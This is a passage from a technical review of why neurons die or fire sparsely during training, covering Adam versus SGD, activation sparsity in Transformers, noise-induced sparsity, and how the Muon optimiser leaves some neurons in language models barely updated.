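Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model this as a random walk that ends when it reaches zero. If a neuron starts at a distance w₀ from zero and the learning rate is η, the probability that it is still active at time t is

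erf(w₀/√(2ηt)).

The neuron's chance of surviving until time t is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within w₀/√(ηt) of zero. It has a 68% chance of surviving until √(ηt) equals w₀, and an 8% chance of surviving until √(ηt) equals 10w₀. Quadrupling the learning rate makes it die four times as fast. In the model every neuron eventually dies, but in a real network the gradients shrink as the network fits the data, so neurons stop dying.

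A test on a small network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits gives evidence of the asymmetry. Gaussian noise killed many neurons when the researchers added it only to the weights of live neurons. When they added it to all the weights, far fewer neurons ended up dead, because the noise could also revive them. In the ResNet-18, more than 99% of the filters that died under Adam never revived. Under SGD with momentum, about 75% of the filters that died were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals came just after the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived filters soon died again.

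Adam may also kill neurons because it uses running averages of past gradients and their squares. Suppose a neuron has been inactive for so long that both averages are close to zero, and then one example activates it. With Adam's usual settings, that single gradient moves a weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size, and most of that movement comes after the example has passed. A rarely active neuron can therefore move far in a bad direction, which may leave it permanently inactive.

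Filters in the ResNet-18 died even without added regularisation, and a larger share died in wider versions. This seems to conflict with the absence of inactive filters in Mehta and colleagues' unpenalised networks, but the ResNet-18 threshold of 0.01 is far looser than their 10⁻¹². A filter can also die because its β is very negative, even if its γ is not small. In one of Mehta and colleagues' unpenalised runs with Adam, 3% of the filters were silent on CIFAR-10 but none had a small γ. Dead filters in a ResNet are therefore evidence of lost capacity, but not of small weights.

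### Transformer neurons that seldom fire

In Transformers, the best-known sparsity is in the activations. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) studied T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 hidden ReLU neurons in each layer. At the start of training, about half of the neurons fired on a typical input. By the end, an average of 2.7% did, ranging from 1.1% to 12% across layers.

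The quiet neurons still fire on some inputs, so they are not dead. The researchers recorded each first-layer neuron's activity on about 410,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, but 99% fired on more than one in a hundred. Even the least active neuron fired on about four tokens. The other layers were similar.

Li and colleagues measured activation sparsity, which doesn't show that the neurons are small, because whether a ReLU neuron fires depends on the direction of w, not its length. They did not measure the norms, and a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens may need large weights if its output matters on those tokens.

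To look for the cause, they trained image Transformers on random labels, on random images, and on an endless supply of random images with random labels. With random labels or random images, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer fired. With endless data, the share rose to between 10% and 20% in the middle layers, still far below the 50% at initialisation. Sparse firing therefore requires neither structure in the data nor the ability to memorise it.

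They suggest that it begins with the first gradient steps. The outgoing weights are random at that point, so an active neuron adds a random vector to the output. On average, this vector increases the squared error in proportion to the square of the activation. Reducing any positive activation therefore lowers the expected loss, whatever the label. The proof covers only initialisation, because training makes the outgoing weights depend on the labels. A network can reduce activations by shrinking the incoming weights, but also by changing their direction or lowering biases.

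### Sparse firing with equal norms

One experiment clearly separates neurons' firing from their size. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10,000 hidden ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean inputs from versions with added Gaussian noise. Each input was a list of 256 numbers that another network had computed from a CIFAR-10 image.

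With more noise, fewer neurons fired on each input. The neurons' biases became negative, and their biases and incoming norms each converged to a shared value. No neurons were dead at this stage. A histogram of incoming norms would have one narrow peak, unlike that of a network with a few large neurons and many small ones.

The noise reaches the output only through neurons that fire, so a neuron passes on less noise if it stays well below its threshold until a strong signal arrives. A negative bias keeps it there, whereas larger incoming weights would amplify the noise as much as the signal. When Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise, the network kept firing sparsely. They found a similar result in a small GPT-2 language model, where adding noise before each hidden layer reduced the share of active neurons in the second layer from 18% to 2%, again with no dead neurons.

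Adam did kill neurons when the reconstruction network was trained past this point, but this did not affect the loss. In a network with three hidden layers, the sparsity under Adam came from dead neurons, and switching to SGD eliminated them. The noise made neurons fire rarely, and the optimiser determined whether those neurons then died.

### Muon learns directions together

Muon, an optimiser used to train several recent language models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. The update to a matrix can be written as a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to approximately 1, so the weights move about as far in weak directions as in strong ones.

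Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon removes the gradual growth in complexity that gradient descent shows from small weights. Their theory covers a simplified Muon without momentum in a two-layer network with no activation function. Gradient flow learns a component of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, with a separate plateau for each component. Under the simplified Muon, the weights for every component grow at the same constant speed in both layers. A component's learned strength is the product of its weights in the two layers, so it grows as the square of time and reaches s after a time proportional to √s.

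With components of strength 4 and 1, gradient flow takes four times as long to learn the weaker one, which stays tiny until the stronger one has been learned. The simplified Muon learns both at once and finishes the weaker one in half the time the stronger one takes. It has none of the unequal exponential growth that keeps some ReLU neurons tiny in the earlier theorems.

Their experiments suggest that this affects what the network learns. They trained a small Transformer to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, using steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it predicted sequences with the unseen step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2. After training with Muon, it predicted the unseen sequences poorly and used its attention heads more equally. In another task, the hidden layer of a linear network had a rank of about 4 after SGD and a much higher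 effective rank after the simplified Muon.

Dragutinović and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work and don't measure individual neurons. Learning all directions at once doesn't imply that all neurons grow. Suppose, for example, that four neurons have two inputs each, and their updates are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Both singular values of the update matrix are 1, as in a Muon update, yet half the neurons don't move. In the modular-addition comparison, Muon with an L2 penalty was among the seven optimisers that left the outgoing norms concentrated.

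### Dead neurons in language models trained with Muon

The same imbalance appears in larger models. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters. When these were trained with Muon, using either SwiGLU or squared-ReLU activations, their neurons split into two groups, one with updates of ordinary size and one with updates near zero.

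If a neuron's averaged gradient has length at most ε, its update under Muon provably has length at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the whole gradient matrix. A neuron with a very small gradient therefore gets a very small update, learns little and may continue to get small gradients. Rescaling every neuron's update to the same length prevented the split, much as rescaling each neuron separately with Nero kept all the neurons in use in the smaller network.

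Dewulf and colleagues then examined two published models that had been trained with Muon. They called a neuron dead if its activity was below 5% of the layer's median and the squared length of its update was below 1% of the average for both of its incoming weight vectors. The updates themselves were then less than about a tenth of the typical length:

| Model | Neurons examined | Dead | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
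| Rnj-1 (8.3 billion parameters) | 524,288 in all layers | About 5,630 (1.1%) | Mostly in the first ten layers |
| Laguna-XS.2 (33.4 billion parameters) | 8,192 in the first layer | About 2,340 (29%) | First layer |

Nearly all the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, so they probably don't specialise in one kind of text. Later layers of Laguna-XS.2 are split into many small sub-networks, each with fewer neurons than inputs. Muon gives the neurons in such layers nearly equal updates, and the researchers found no dead neurons there. They regard both counts as preliminary because they had only the finished models and couldn't follow the neurons through training.

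"Dead" in this study means weakly active and barely updated, and the study doesn't report how large these neurons' weights are. With weight decay, the weights of a neuron that gets almost no updates should shrink. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) finds that without weight decay, weight matrices grow under Muon, mainly because the norms of their rows increase. In a hidden layer, each row holds one neuron's incoming weights, so a neuron that Muon barely updates would stay about the same size and be small only relative to the neurons that grew.
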